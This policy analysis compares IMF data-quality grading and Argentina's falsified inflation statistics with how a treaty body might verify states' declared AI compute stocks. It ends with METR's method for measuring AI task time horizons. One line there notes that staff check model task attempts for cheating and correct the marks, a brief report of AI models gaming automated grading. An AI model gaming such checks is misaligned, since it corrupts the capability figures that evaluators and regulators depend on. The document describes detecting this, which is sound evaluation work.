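Before a visit, the IMF team writes a policy note, an internal paper on what it plans to discuss, and other departments comment on it. The Statistics Department adds a factsheet that compares the country's data with those of countries in the same region or income group. Under IMF guidance from December 2025, staff should not share the factsheet with the country's authorities or include it in the published report. If the data are likely to be rated C or D, the team should also consult the Statistics Department before it travels.

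The IMF then sends a team to the country. For India's 2025 consultation, the team visited Bangalore, Chennai, Mumbai and New Delhi from 4 to 18 September, according to the IMF's *India 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025). Its eleven members included four from the IMF's office in India and one from the Statistics Department. They met the governor of the central bank, the government's chief economic adviser, other senior officials and representatives of the private sector. India's incoming representative on the Executive Board and two of his staff sat in on some meetings.

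The team finished its report on 6 November, and the Executive Board discussed it on 21 November. Inflation had meanwhile dropped from 1.5% in September to about 0.25% in October, so staff gave the directors a short update and said that the new figure did not change their overall assessment. India's Executive Director, Urjit Patel, argued in a written reply, among other things, that staff were too pessimistic about the effect of American tariffs. The IMF issued its press notice on 26 November, and India agreed to the report's publication. The notice summarises the directors' views in five paragraphs, ending with one sentence on data quality.

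The press notice came 69 days after the visit ended. That is quick for a report on a whole economy, but a compute stock growing at China's recent rate would rise by almost a fifth in that time. A yearly consultation could therefore examine how a state counts its chips and settle disagreements about definitions, but it could not replace the monthly figures. Staff could also update the governing body on the day it meets, as IMF staff did with India's inflation rate.

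The India report also contains a table that would be easy to copy. For each of 16 indicators, it gives the period of the latest figure and the date on which the IMF received it. The figure for India's foreign reserves on 19 September 2025 arrived a week later. The combined accounts of the central and state governments for the year to March 2023 arrived in December 2024, almost 21 months after that year ended. A similar table for compute would show how old each part of a national total was.

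### From a questionnaire to one grade

The A to D grade in an Article IV report comes from a procedure the IMF introduced in February 2024. *Review of the Framework for Data Adequacy Assessment for Surveillance* (2023) sets out 18 questions: three on the national accounts, two on consumer prices, five on government finances, three on trade and cross-border finance, four on money and banking, and one on whether these sectors' figures agree with one another. Most questions concern the data's coverage, level of detail, consistency, or frequency and timeliness. For each question, the IMF team judges whether the data are good enough for its own analysis.

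The country team arrives at the grade in five steps:

1. The team answers each question with a grade from A to D.
2. A spreadsheet converts the grades into scores from 1 to 4 and takes the median, or middle value, for each sector.
3. The spreadsheet displays the results as a heatmap, a coloured table of all the grades, together with a median for the country.
4. If a sector's median seems misleading, the team can override it. It must disclose the original median in a footnote and explain the change, and two other departments have to approve it.
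5. The team chooses the overall grade itself and explains any departure from the country's median.

India's 2025 heatmap contains the following grades. It includes an answer to a question that was not among the original 18, on the consistency of the external statistics.

| Sector | Coverage | Level of detail | Consistency | Frequency and timeliness | Sector grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National accounts | C | B | – | A | C |
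| Consumer prices | C | – | – | A | B |
| Government finances | C | B for operations, A for debt | B | C | B |
| External sector | A | B | B | A | B |
| Money and banking | C | B for general statistics, B for bank health | – | B | B |
| Agreement between sectors | – | – | B | – | B |

India's overall grade was a B, meaning that its data have some shortcomings but are broadly adequate for surveillance. The national accounts are the only sector where staff overrode the spreadsheet's grade. The scores of 3, 2 and 1 have a median of 2, or a B, but staff gave extra weight to coverage and lowered the grade to a C. They explained this weighting in a footnote but did not state the original B, so readers have to work it out. Under the guidance that staff completed a month later, the footnote should include the original grade.

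Consumer prices have the same problem, but staff did not adjust the median rating. India was still measuring inflation with a basket of goods from 2011/12, which earned a C for coverage. It published the index promptly, which earned an A. The median of a C and an A is a B, so consumer prices got a B despite the outdated basket.

Coverage got a C in four of the five sectors where staff assessed it, yet only one of those sectors got a C overall. Coverage is probably the most important quality of a compute total, since a ministry that overlooks a few large data centres can miss hundreds of thousands of chips. A certifier that combined ratings the way the IMF does could still give such a ministry a good overall grade.

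Suppose the certifier's staff grade a state's compute stock figures on five questions. The figures appear monthly (A) and on the promised dates (A). They are reasonably broken down by chip type (B) and mostly agree with the import statistics (B). But the ministry has left out every foreign-owned data centre, so coverage gets a D. The scores are 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4, with a median of 2, so the state gets a B overall despite the omission. The mean is also 2, so using it instead would give the same grade.

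The state's treaty obligations depend on the total, and the D means that the total is useless for that purpose, even if a B might be a fair summary of these five answers for an economist, who can allow for a known gap. Staff could override the median, as they did for India's national accounts, but a government that stood to gain from the B would contest the change. It would be safer to set a rule in advance that a total used in a trigger can be graded no higher than its lowest grade for coverage or accuracy. Other weaknesses, such as too little detail, could still be counted through the median.

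The IMF's scale also has no grade for unusable data. The lowest grade, D, means the data are "minimally sufficient" for surveillance, though with serious gaps. This makes sense for the IMF, whose economists have to advise a country however bad its statistics are. A treaty certifier must be able to refuse a certificate, so it needs a fifth grade for figures that cannot support any conclusion about the threshold.

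### India's C, its reply and the new GDP series

The IMF report gives several reasons for the C grade. India's national accounts used 2011/12 as their base year, so they weighted industries by their relative importance more than a decade earlier. Estimates of GDP from production and from spending sometimes differed considerably, perhaps because the spending data missed part of the informal economy. India also did not publish seasonally adjusted quarterly figures.

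Another reason was the way statisticians removed inflation from the figures. Suppose a factory buys materials for 60 and sells goods for 100, so it adds 40 in value. The next year, the only change is that the same materials cost 54, so value added at current prices rises to 46. Under single deflation, statisticians divide this by an index of output prices, which has not changed, and record growth of 15%. Under double deflation, they adjust sales and materials separately, each for its own price changes, get 100 − 60 = 40, and correctly record no growth. The IMF found that India relied too much on single deflation. India also adjusted its figures with wholesale prices because it had no producer price index, which tracks the prices that producers receive.

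A compute inventory could go wrong in a similar way. If a ministry counts every chip as one H100, a company can replace 10,000 old chips with 10,000 new ones that are twice as fast without changing the total. A reviewer who only checks whether the ministry counted the chips correctly would find no error.

In his reply to the Board, Patel cited the overall finding that India's data are broadly adequate and did not mention the C grade for its national accounts. He argued that a producer price index might make little difference in some sectors, because India's wholesale prices already exclude taxes, but added that an expert group was working on one. India was also extending double deflation, and staff had promised to reconsider the grades once the new GDP series was out. These points are reasonable, but they mostly describe future improvements and do not show that the C was wrong. The Indian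 press paid more attention to the lower grade. Scroll ran the headline *India’s GDP, other national accounts data given ‘C’ grade by IMF* and noted that the national accounts had received the same grade the year before.

India introduced the new series in February 2026. According to Financial Express' *India’s GDP revision 'welcome', consistent with advice*, it uses 2022/23 as the base year, draws on new data sources and applies double deflation and a new producer price index. The 2025 report had put growth in April to June 2025 at 7.8%. Business Today's *Better data, sharper accuracy* reports a later official figure of 6.9% for the same quarter. The quarter had already ended, so the difference must come from the new methods and data.

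An IMF spokeswoman said in September 2026 that the new production and producer price indices should help improve India's GDP estimates. In October, the head of the IMF's Asia and Pacific Department called the changes "entirely consistent with the advice we've been giving them", though he saw room for improvement. Both officials praised the methods at a time when people in India were arguing over the latest growth figures. Outlook India's headline, *IMF Backs India's GDP Data Reforms* (2026), is accurate, but a reader could easily take it as support for the growth rate, much as people misread the IMF's praise for Nigeria's revision.

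The IMF had not yet regraded India's data when its officials made these comments. The next Article IV consultation was due in November 2026, according to Business Today's *Quality jobs and higher productivity hold the key to India’s 6.8% growth*. Early praise for an economic statistic does little harm. But a compute certifier should not comment publicly on a revised method until it has finished assessing it, because a state could quote any praise in a dispute over its treaty obligations.

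### Why most countries got good grades

In 2016, the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office examined how the institution used data. According to the IMF review of 2023, the evaluators found that staff tended to grade countries' data more favourably than the facts warranted, partly because they paid too little attention to data quality. Staff also worried about damaging relations with the authorities and about undermining their own analysis, since calling the data poor invites doubts about the advice based on them. The evaluators said that governments and the Executive Board largely ignored the appendix in which the grades appeared.

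The IMF's December 2025 guidance also attributes to the 2016 evaluation the finding that more than 85% of country teams rated data adequate or broadly adequate in 2022. The evaluators could not have found this six years earlier. In the 2023 review, IMF staff give the percentage, which they took from the latest Article IV reports, and the evaluators' criticism appears in the next sentence.

The percentage alone does not show that the grades were too generous, because 85% of countries may have had adequate data. The evaluators' judgement that staff were too lenient is stronger evidence, but it concerns an earlier period. Together they suggest that the criticism had not led to many bad grades by 2022.

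The old scale may have contributed to the problem. It had only three grades: adequate, broadly adequate, and serious shortcomings that significantly hamper surveillance. A team that found moderately bad data had to choose between a mild grade and a harsh one, and many chose the mild one. The new C grade, for shortcomings that "somewhat hamper" surveillance, falls between the two. Staff must also explain their grades, and the explanation now appears in an annex to the main report, where directors are more likely to read it. If the overall grade is C or D, the main text must discuss how the data shortcomings affect the analysis.

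Some changes during drafting made the new system less strict. Twenty country teams tried out an early version in 2019 and found that the questionnaire took only a few hours. The IMF's regional departments later worried about the workload, so the Statistics Department cut the questionnaire from 30 questions to 18. It removed factual questions, such as the age of the GDP base year, and put that information in the internal factsheets. Reviewers inside the IMF can compare a team's answers with these facts, but outsiders see only the answers and the team's explanation.

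India's grades suggest that staff are now willing to criticise a large member's most prominent statistic, though one country is little evidence. India also lost no rights and took on no duties because of the C. If a compute grade could lead to inspections or delay a large project, governments would press much harder for a good one. The certifier should therefore publish the facts behind each grade, including the share of operators that replied and the latest comparison with import data. Outsiders could then recognise a lenient grade without trusting the certifier.

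### What visitors would need to see

An IMF mission learns about the economy mostly from conversations and tables. Officials explain their figures, and companies may give their view of business conditions. The mission has no right to enter a factory, open a bank's ledgers or search a ministry's files, and a compute certifier would need much more access than that.

| Evidence | What an IMF mission can get | What a compute certifier would need |
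|---|---|---|
| The national total | The member has to supply it | The total and a register of the clusters behind it |
| The compilers' explanations | Meetings with officials | Meetings, and access to the working files |
| Individual companies' figures | Only if the member or the company volunteers them | Every large operator's return |
| Physical evidence | No right of entry | Visits to declared sites and, in some cases, to undeclared ones |
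| A comparison from elsewhere | Staff estimates and outside data | Chip makers' sales records, trade data and outside estimates |

IMF staff can check a country's figures without physical evidence because many separate institutions record the same economic activity. A false export figure may conflict with the trading partner's import figure, the tax receipts and the banks' foreign-currency accounts. Fewer such records exist for compute. Import data and electricity use can suggest that a total is wrong, but somebody has to enter the data centers to count the chips.

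Counting chips on site is fairly simple in principle. An H100 server usually holds eight chips, so a site that declares 48,000 H100s should have 6,000 servers. Inspectors could count the servers, pick 60 at random and have the operator open them. If the contents of one server in 20 didn't match the register, inspectors would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch. If only one in 100 didn't match, the chance would drop to about 45%, but such a small discrepancy would rarely affect a national total.

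Serial numbers would make the check stronger. Inspectors could compare the numbers on the sampled chips with the manufacturer's shipping records and with a register of the kind Scher and colleagues propose. A chip missing from the register would be evidence that the register was incomplete, even if the number of servers was right.

The certifier also has to decide which sites to visit. Suppose a state has 40 large data centres and the certifier inspects ten a year at random. If the state has understated the chips at ten of the 40, the certifier has about a 96% chance of visiting at least one of them. But if the state has hidden all the extra chips at a single site, the chance is only 25%. The certifier should therefore visit the largest sites every year and choose the rest at random.

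Nuclear safeguards combine declarations with inspections in this way. States declare their nuclear material, and operators keep accounts of what they receive, ship and hold. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency compare those accounts with what they find, and leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved material between visits. For compute, the register of clusters would take the place of the material accounts. Seals on racks and cameras at loading bays could show whether chips had left a building.

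Chips are easier to count than nuclear material because they are separate objects. A plant that processes uranium in bulk can only measure how much it has, and some material always sticks to pipes or ends up in waste, so the accounts never match exactly. But inspectors can wipe surfaces to collect traces of nuclear material, sometimes long after somebody has removed it. Chips leave no such traces, so the certifier would have to rely on delivery records, cameras and electricity bills to check whether any had been in a building.

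Inspecting only the declared sites is not enough. Iraq accepted inspections of its declared nuclear material while it secretly pursued a weapons programme, and the programme became known only after the Gulf War of 1991. The member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors wider access, including to places where a state has declared no nuclear material.

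Wider access would be the hardest part to negotiate. A state might let inspectors into its commercial data centres but refuse a visit to an unlisted warehouse, which could be a military site. The automatic inspections that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose would help, but they require a reliable way to spot anomalies from outside.

### Checking declarations against outside estimates

Researchers already estimate how much compute companies have and use. Epoch AI, the research organisation that supplied the paired estimates in the European study of training compute, tracks AI models and data centres. It classes its figures for models by how uncertain they are. "Confident" estimates should be within a factor of three of the true value, "likely" ones within a factor of ten and "speculative" ones within a factor of 30.

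Even a confident estimate is thus much less precise than a declaration under the EU's rules, which allow a margin of 30%. If Epoch AI put a training run at 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP with this degree of confidence, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.9 × 10^26 to 8.1 × 10^26. The estimate would easily show that the run was above the EU's threshold of 10^25, but not whether it was above 3 × 10^26.

Satellite images show a data centre's buildings and cooling equipment, and permits often state its power supply. To estimate the number of chips from the power supply, an analyst has to guess how much of the power serves AI and how much each chip needs, as the hypothetical ministry did for its 18 silent operators.

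Adding up the estimates for many sites reduces the percentage error. If the estimates for ten equally large sites are each off by about 40%, and the errors are unrelated, the total is off by about 13%. But an analyst who assumes too much power per chip will make the same mistake at every site, and adding more sites will not correct it. Inspectors could help correct it by measuring the power per chip at several data centres. Outside analysts could then use the result to improve their estimates for the others, provided the certifier can publish it without revealing any one company's figures.

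Under the IMF guidance, staff who replace an official figure with their own estimate must label it and explain why in the data annex. If their estimate of a key indicator differs greatly from the official one, the guidance encourages them to describe their method too. In India's case, staff did not replace any official statistics with estimates, despite the C rating for the national accounts.

A compute certifier could print the declared total and the outside estimates side by side. If a state declares 900,000 chips and outsiders estimate between 700,000 and 1.6 million, the comparison gives no reason to doubt the state. If the ranges from several independent groups start above 1.1 million, the certifier should ask for an explanation and send inspectors. It should not change the state's obligations on that evidence alone, because the groups may share a wrong assumption about how much power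 each chip needs. In Argentina, private estimates of inflation gave outsiders a similar reason to question the official figures.

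## Acting on figures that look false: Argentina's inflation and growth data

When outside estimates contradict a state's figure, the certifier must decide how hard to press the government to correct it and what to do if the government refuses. The IMF has censured a country over inaccurate figures only once, when it censured Argentina. The affair lasted almost ten years, from early 2007, when the government took control of the consumer price index, to November 2016, when the IMF lifted the censure.

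### The takeover of the price index

Inflation in Argentina reached 12.3% in 2005, as the economy recovered from the crisis of 2001–02. *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2016) describes how the government tried price controls and boycotts of some shops, and also pressured INDEC, the national statistics institute. The government asked which shops INDEC's price collectors visited, and wanted INDEC to use the controlled price of a product even if the shop did not have it for sale. Guillermo Moreno, the official in charge of domestic trade, tried to get individual price records that were confidential by law.

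In January 2007 Moreno's assistant came to INDEC to check its latest estimates, and Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the price index, was suspended. The government dismissed her in February and gave the assistant her job. Reported monthly inflation fell from 1.1% in January to 0.4% in February. Over a year, the first rate would raise prices by about 14% and the second by about 5%.

INDEC's employees told the public what had happened and protested every month. A federal prosecutor reported serious irregularities in May 2007. INDEC stopped publishing several detailed price series and announced changes of method it never explained. In September 2007 it altered Mendoza province's inflation rate before publication, and in 2008 it dropped a national index that used prices from seven provinces.

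Much of this would have counted against INDEC within weeks under the DQAF's integrity heading. Showing that the inflation rate was false took longer because it required a second measure of prices.

### Independent measures of inflation

Several other measures of inflation were soon available. Provinces had their own price indexes, Bevacqua continued INDEC's old method at a think tank, and consultancies made private estimates. From March 2008 a website published indexes based on supermarkets' online prices. According to *Real Inflation Argentina* (2017), the website's own history, the site applied INDEC's pre-2007 methods to daily prices from two large supermarkets in Buenos Aires.

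The unofficial measures of inflation averaged about ten percentage points above the official rate. The gap was wider for 2012, for which the government reported 10.8% and a group of private economists reported 25.6%, according to the Bangkok Post.

The most careful test came from Alberto Cavallo, the economist who had created the website. For *Online and official price indexes* (Cavallo, 2013), he used software to record supermarkets' online prices every day from October 2007 to March 2011, with about 20,000 products per shop. He averaged the price changes within each category, such as milk, and gave each category the weight it had in the official index. Online inflation in Argentina averaged 20.14% a year, while the official rate for the same kinds of goods was 8.38%.

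A flaw in the method is unlikely to explain the gap between Argentina's online and official inflation rates, because it would have had to affect Argentina alone. In Chile, the online rate was 3.00% and the official rate 3.19%. In Venezuela, where Cavallo had to use a cruder unweighted index, the rates were 27.43% and 29.38%. The averages were also close in Brazil and Colombia.

Cavallo also tested other explanations for the gap. Inflation was still far above the official rate when he used prices from a second supermarket with richer customers, and when he counted only goods under price controls. He then used online prices to calculate the cost of the basket of basic foods that INDEC used to measure extreme poverty. By March 2011, that cost had risen by 91%, against 31% in the official figures. Online food prices jumped in March 2008, when striking farmers blocked roads, but the official cost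 of the basket barely moved.

Argentina's official inflation series rose and fell with inflation measured from online prices, but at roughly a third of its level. Cavallo infers that officials probably changed the totals at the final stage, which only a handful of people saw, instead of altering thousands of individual prices. If so, a certifier with its own copies of the collected prices could have found the change by recalculating the index.

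Outside estimates of compute need a similar test. A group that estimates chip numbers from satellite images and power supplies should first publish its results for states whose totals inspectors have verified. If its estimates are within 10% of the verified totals for four states but 60% above the total declared by a fifth, unverified state, the certifier has a strong reason to inspect the fifth. Without the four comparisons, the gap might simply reflect a poor method.

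### Pressure on people who published other figures

In February 2011 Moreno asked private consultants to explain how they calculated inflation, and most refused. In March the government fined some of them 500,000 pesos each. A judge rejected the fines in May, but in September consultants received letters threatening them with criminal prosecution if they kept publishing. Opposition members of Congress, who were immune from prosecution, began publishing an average of the private estimates.

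The government also pressed the provinces to change or drop their indexes. Many provinces relied on federal money, and Cavallo reports that seven announced they would stop publishing. His own data were harder to suppress because his software could collect Argentine prices from outside the country.

A state that hides chips could likewise threaten domestic researchers who count its data centres, though it could not easily stop foreign groups from buying satellite images. The treaty should forbid governments from punishing people for publishing estimates, and should let the certifier treat such punishment as grounds for an inspection, since a government that reports its chips accurately has less reason to silence critics.

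Survey evidence suggests that Argentine households corrected for the usual gap between official and unofficial inflation figures. In December 2012, Cavallo and colleagues gave people in an online survey one of several official or unofficial figures and asked what they thought inflation was. People reacted to an official rate of 10% much as they did to an unofficial rate of 20%. The 3,138 respondents were much better educated than the average Argentine, so the population as a whole may have been less good at this.

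Readers who think a statistic is false can adjust it privately, but a treaty has to apply its threshold to a particular number. If the certifier routinely added 10% to a state's declarations, the state could start understating its compute stock by 20%.

### The effects on growth figures and debt

False inflation figures also distort estimates of real (inflation-adjusted) GDP growth. If the value of output rises by 27% and prices rise by 20%, real growth is about 6%. If statisticians assume that prices rose by only 10%, they will calculate real growth of more than 15%.

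Few people would have believed such growth, and INDEC did not use the consumer price index to calculate it. By late 2012, the index was rising at about 10% a year, while the price measure in INDEC's GDP accounts was rising at about 20%. The two had moved closely together before 2007. An economist could therefore find evidence of a problem in INDEC's own publications, without collecting prices independently.

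Cavallo used online prices to recalculate GDP and estimated growth of 0.5% in early 2011, compared with almost 10% in the official figures. He called the estimate rough, and it seems to have been much too low, since the revised series Argentina published in 2016 shows growth of about 6% for 2011 as a whole. The online prices came from supermarkets, and are a poor guide to the prices of machinery or exports. They gave good reason to distrust the official growth rate, but were not enough to produce a reliable replacement.

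The 2016 revision still lowered Argentina's growth figures for the previous eleven years, according to Oxford Economics' *Country Economic Forecasts* (2016). The old figures also mattered to holders of a security that paid out only if GDP growth was high enough.

Low inflation figures saved the government money on bonds whose value rose with the official price index. Between October 2007 and March 2011, the official supermarket index rose by 35% and the online index by more than 100%. A 100-peso bond tied to the official supermarket index would have grown to 135 pesos, and one tied to the online index to more than 200. The actual saving per bond differed somewhat because the bonds followed the full consumer price index.

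These savings were probably not the main motive. Cavallo and colleagues point out that the government's own pension funds held most of the inflation-linked debt, so much of the loss fell on another part of the state. New borrowing also became expensive, with Argentina paying 15% interest on debt it sold to Venezuela in 2008. Cavallo thinks the government more likely wanted to hide what it believed was a brief rise in inflation, and then found it increasingly hard to admit the truth.

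A government could slip into hiding chips in the same way. It might leave out 50,000 chips to stay below the threshold until the next election, expecting to declare them later. By then it would have bought more, and declaring the true total would reveal both the extra chips and the earlier false declaration.

### What the IMF demanded and how Argentina responded

The IMF was in a weak position to investigate because Argentina had repaid its remaining IMF debt, about $9.5 billion, in January 2006 and was the only G20 country that refused the yearly review. In late 2010, Argentina invited the IMF to help design a new national price index. Because the project was repeatedly delayed, Cavallo thought it was probably a way to avoid sanctions. In July 2011, more than four years after the takeover of INDEC, the Executive Board found Argentina in breach of its duty to supply accurate data.

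In February 2012 the IMF (2012) gave Argentina 180 days to carry out specific measures to address its inflation and GDP data. The IMF's Board regretted that Argentina had not improved its price index but noted that it planned some work on its GDP data. In September the IMF (2012) issued a formal statement of concern, a step that can precede a censure. It found too little progress, called for action without delay and asked the Managing Director to report again by 17 December.

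The IMF then censured Argentina on 1 February 2013 and set a new deadline of 29 September for it to bring both statistics into line with international guidelines (IMF, 2013). None of these public statements listed the individual measures Argentina had to take, so it was hard for outsiders to judge how much it had done. A compute certifier should publish such a list, leaving out only details that would reveal a company's affairs or a secret site.

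Argentina's economy minister, Hernán Lorenzino, promised to introduce a new price index in the last quarter of 2013. The Bretton Woods Project's *Fund censures Argentina over inflation figures* reports that he also accused the IMF of "unequal treatment and double standards". His ministry argued that many countries had changed how they measured prices and unemployment. President Cristina Kirchner suggested that the IMF was really angry about her government's policy of reducing debt. Brazil called the censure counterproductive.

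The charge of a double standard was partly fair. The IMF had never censured a member before, and Cavallo and colleagues cite research that found signs of manipulation in other countries' statistics, including Greece's debt figures. But the ministry's comparison was weak, because although governments often change their methods, few dismiss the head of the price index and fine people for publishing other estimates. If the IMF had been too lenient with other countries, it had reason to investigate them too, but that did not make Argentina's figures accurate.

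A compute certifier would probably face the same complaint in its first serious case. It could answer more easily if it had published its criteria for opening an investigation, particularly if it had already applied them to an ally of its most powerful members.

Argentina missed the September deadline. In December 2013 the IMF acknowledged this but took account of Argentina's continuing work and set a new timetable (IMF 2013). Argentina had to publish a new national price index and revised GDP estimates by the end of March 2014, and take further steps by the end of September 2014 and the end of February 2015. The Managing Director would report to the Board within 45 days of each deadline.

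Argentina introduced a new price index in early 2014 and revised its GDP series the same year. The index's monthly inflation rates were at first similar to unofficial estimates, but the two diverged again within a few months. In April the government announced that it would stop publishing the official poverty rate. A new index could be published by a deadline and later become inaccurate, so a compute certifier should keep a case open until several successive declarations have passed its checks.

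Mauricio Macri, an opposition politician, became president in December 2015. INDEC's new director compared the institute to "scorched earth" and suspended the price indexes. Bevacqua returned as technical director and announced in January that a new consumer price index would take eight months. The government dismissed her again in February.

By August 2016 Argentina had launched a new price index, and the IMF judged the country's revised GDP series broadly in line with international standards (IMF 2016). In September an IMF team made the first Article IV visit since 2006 (IMF 2016). On 9 November the IMF's Board concluded that the price index also met international standards and lifted the censure.

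Argentina therefore had no official consumer price index for several months while it repaired its statistics. A compute treaty should allow for such a gap. Otherwise, a reforming government might keep reporting its predecessor's false total to avoid missing a deadline.

### The ladder of sanctions and its new timetable

In 2003 IMF staff proposed more flexible remedies, short of declaring a member ineligible for loans. The IMF's *Strengthening the Effectiveness of Article VIII, Section 5*, a Board decision first adopted in 2004, sets out the resulting procedure.

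| Step | What happens | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | The Managing Director warns the member of a coming report to the Board | The member gets at least a month to reply |
| Report | The Managing Director describes the breach and may suggest remedies | The Board considers the report within 90 days |
| Remedial action | The Board finds a breach and may call for specific improvements | The Board sets a deadline, normally no more than 90 days for supplying missing data |
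| Censure | The Board lists the measures that the member has failed to take | The Board may set a new deadline |
| Ineligibility | The Board bars the member from the IMF's general resources | Possible after the member fails to act on the censure |
| Suspended voting | The member loses its voting and related rights | Possible six months after ineligibility |
| Compulsory withdrawal | The Managing Director may start proceedings to expel the member | Possible six months after the suspension |

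The member can stop the process at the letter stage by showing that it lacked the capacity to do better. After finding a breach, the Board may extend a deadline or ask for further measures before it considers a censure, and no rule forces it to declare a censured member ineligible for loans. Argentina remained under censure for three years and nine months without losing access to loans.

The December 2025 guidance is meant to speed up the stages before the Board becomes involved. IMF staff have four months from when they notice a problem to resolve it with the authorities. If they fail, they have another six months for more senior contacts, which may include a mission to the country. The Managing Director should then send the letter within two months, so the process should take about a year. Complicated cases can take longer, but the deadline for replying to the letter should fall within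 18 months of the start. Staff should move faster if a member plainly has the data and refuses to hand them over.

Under this timetable, the letter stage in Argentina's case might have ended in 2008 if staff had noticed the problem as soon as the takeover happened. But more than five years passed between the Board's finding of breach and the end of the censure, and the new timetable does not limit that part of the process.

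The guidance also lets a member that failed to send a figure resolve the matter by sending it late, but a member that sent an inaccurate figure cannot resolve it simply by sending the correct one, unless the mistake was due to a lack of capacity. Without this rule, a government could file a false total and correct it, without consequence, only if someone noticed.

A compute treaty should include the same rule but with lighter consequences for a state that corrects its own figure before anyone has questioned it. Otherwise, a new minister who discovers that a predecessor hid 80,000 chips would have good reason to keep quiet.

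### Why Argentina changed course

The IMF's threats probably had a limited effect. Argentina owed the IMF nothing and had promised not to ask for more money, so losing access to IMF loans would have done the Kirchner government little harm in the short run. The new price index and GDP series of 2014 appeared at about the time the IMF had demanded, which suggests that the timetable had some influence, but the timetable did not keep the price index accurate.

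Argentina's wish to borrow abroad may explain more of what happened in 2014. Around the same time, the Kirchner government was settling disputes with the Spanish oil company Repsol and with the Paris Club, a group of creditor governments. Publishing more believable statistics was consistent with this attempt to improve relations with foreign lenders and investors.

The decisive change came with the 2015 election. Public Finance Focus' *Argentina’s improved inflation data passes IMF test* (2016) describes the repair of INDEC as one of Macri's main campaign promises. Argentines had seen for years that official inflation didn't match shop prices, so the promise appealed to voters. The new government suspended the discredited indexes within weeks rather than wait for the IMF's next review.

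Macri also wanted access to credit. In April 2016, his government sold $16.5 billion of bonds after settling with hedge funds that had refused earlier debt deals. The censure was still in force, so investors evidently did not require its removal before lending. In 2018, Argentina agreed on a loan of about $50 billion with the IMF. An unresolved censure would have made that loan harder to obtain, but there is little sign that the government was planning to borrow from the IMF when it repaired the statistics.

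The IMF did help a government that already wanted accurate figures, by giving the reformers technical advice, a standard to meet and an outside verdict on the result. A compute treaty could not rely on voters to elect such a government, because voters who notice rising food prices would rarely notice that a ministry had left a data centre out of its figures.

### Venezuela and missing data

The IMF issued its second censure in May 2018, against Venezuela, which had stopped supplying required data, including trade figures, as its economy collapsed. The Board had found Venezuela in breach in November 2017 and censured it about six months later, whereas the same step took a year and a half for Argentina. It is easier to prove that data are missing than that they are false, because the Board does not have to establish the correct number.

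Cavallo's comparison suggests that Venezuela reported high inflation fairly accurately up to 2011. In the following years, its central bank increasingly withheld figures. In late 2018 Venezuela sent some data to the IMF, and in May 2019 the central bank published an inflation rate of about 130,000% for 2018. It is unclear how much the censure contributed to this partial return to reporting.

In 2019 the IMF suspended its dealings with Venezuela because members disagreed over who was the country's legitimate leader. That suspension, not the censure, prevented Venezuela from using its share, worth about $5 billion, of the reserve assets that the IMF distributed to members in 2021. Venezuela remains a member in 2026, so the case has never reached the last step, expulsion.

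A compute treaty would have to specify who reports for a state whose government is disputed, because data centres there could continue training models during the dispute. The certifier could ask operators to keep sending their returns directly to it, if the treaty had already given it that right.

A state close to a compute threshold might also want to withhold data, since the IMF's rules make that safer than lying. Assuming that uncounted capacity exists would remove much of this advantage.

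### A state that needs no loan

A state with a large compute stock is likely to be rich and may make its own chips, so it could be hard to pressure. A letter from the certifier would still have some effect, because officials would have to answer specific questions and a false answer could embarrass them later. But a month's notice would also give the state time to move chips, so inspectors should seal or photograph suspicious sites before the letter goes out. The IMF has less need for this precaution, because past inflation, unlike chips, cannot be moved before an inspection.

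A report to the governing body would let other parties compare the certifier's evidence with their own intelligence. The state could also fix the problem much faster than Argentina, which needed months to build a new price index. It could list the missing sites, admit inspectors and recount the chips within perhaps 30 days.

Censure works mainly through the reactions of others. Foreign customers might worry about using a censured state's cloud companies, and other governments might be slower to approve chip exports to it. At home, its leaders could present the censure as an attack by rivals, much as Kirchner linked the IMF's decision to her debt policy. Censure alone would probably not change the behaviour of a state that regarded its AI programme as vital to national security.

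Ineligibility for loans would not deter such a state, so the treaty body would have to withhold something else, such as access to imported chips, which would matter to some countries. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose requires written approval for large training runs, and inspectors could refuse it until the state corrected its declaration. If the state went ahead without approval, it would be openly violating the treaty rather than disputing a statistic.

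Losing voting rights could hurt a state that wanted a say in future thresholds, but this penalty is difficult to impose on a powerful member. The IMF needs 70% of the total votes to suspend a member's voting rights and 85% to expel it. Argentina has less than 1% of the votes, while the United States has about 16.5%, enough to block its own expulsion. If a compute treaty weighted votes by chip stocks, the states with the most chips would have similar protection. The treaty should therefore exclude the accused state's votes from decisions on its case.

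Expulsion would be especially damaging to a compute treaty. The IMF could carry on without Argentina, but expelling the United States or China would end inspectors' access to one of the world's largest chip stocks. It would also free the expelled state from the duties it had tried to avoid.

The other parties could instead relax their own obligations. Treaty law generally allows parties to suspend a treaty after a serious breach, but a complete suspension could start the race that the treaty was meant to prevent. A more limited response would be to raise their thresholds by the amount the state had hidden. If inspectors found 200,000 undeclared chips, each of the other parties could have 200,000 more before the heavier duties applied. The higher thresholds would last until the state corrected its total and passed a new inspection. The state would gain less from hiding chips, though the other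 parties could expand somewhat further without closer scrutiny.

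## Certifying figures for what AI systems can do

Inspectors who doubt a chip count can recount the chips, but a capability figure depends on how the test was set up, and two careful testers can get very different numbers for the same AI system. A certifier would have to examine each choice the testers made, as an assessor examines the survey behind an inflation rate.

### From a set of tasks to a time horizon

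The best-known capability figure comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced its task time horizon at a 50% success rate. The hours are those that people need for the tasks, not how long the system can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, producing it takes six steps:

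1. Staff assemble tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score automatically.
2. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it mostly uses expert estimates.
3. Staff choose a harness, also called a scaffold, which is the software that gives the model its tools and manages its work.
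4. The model attempts each task six times, within limits on time and on the amount of text it processes.
5. The program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Staff then look for cheating and correct the marks.
6. Staff fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people need.

In an analysis from March, METR (2026) gives a formula for the curve that is equivalent to:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

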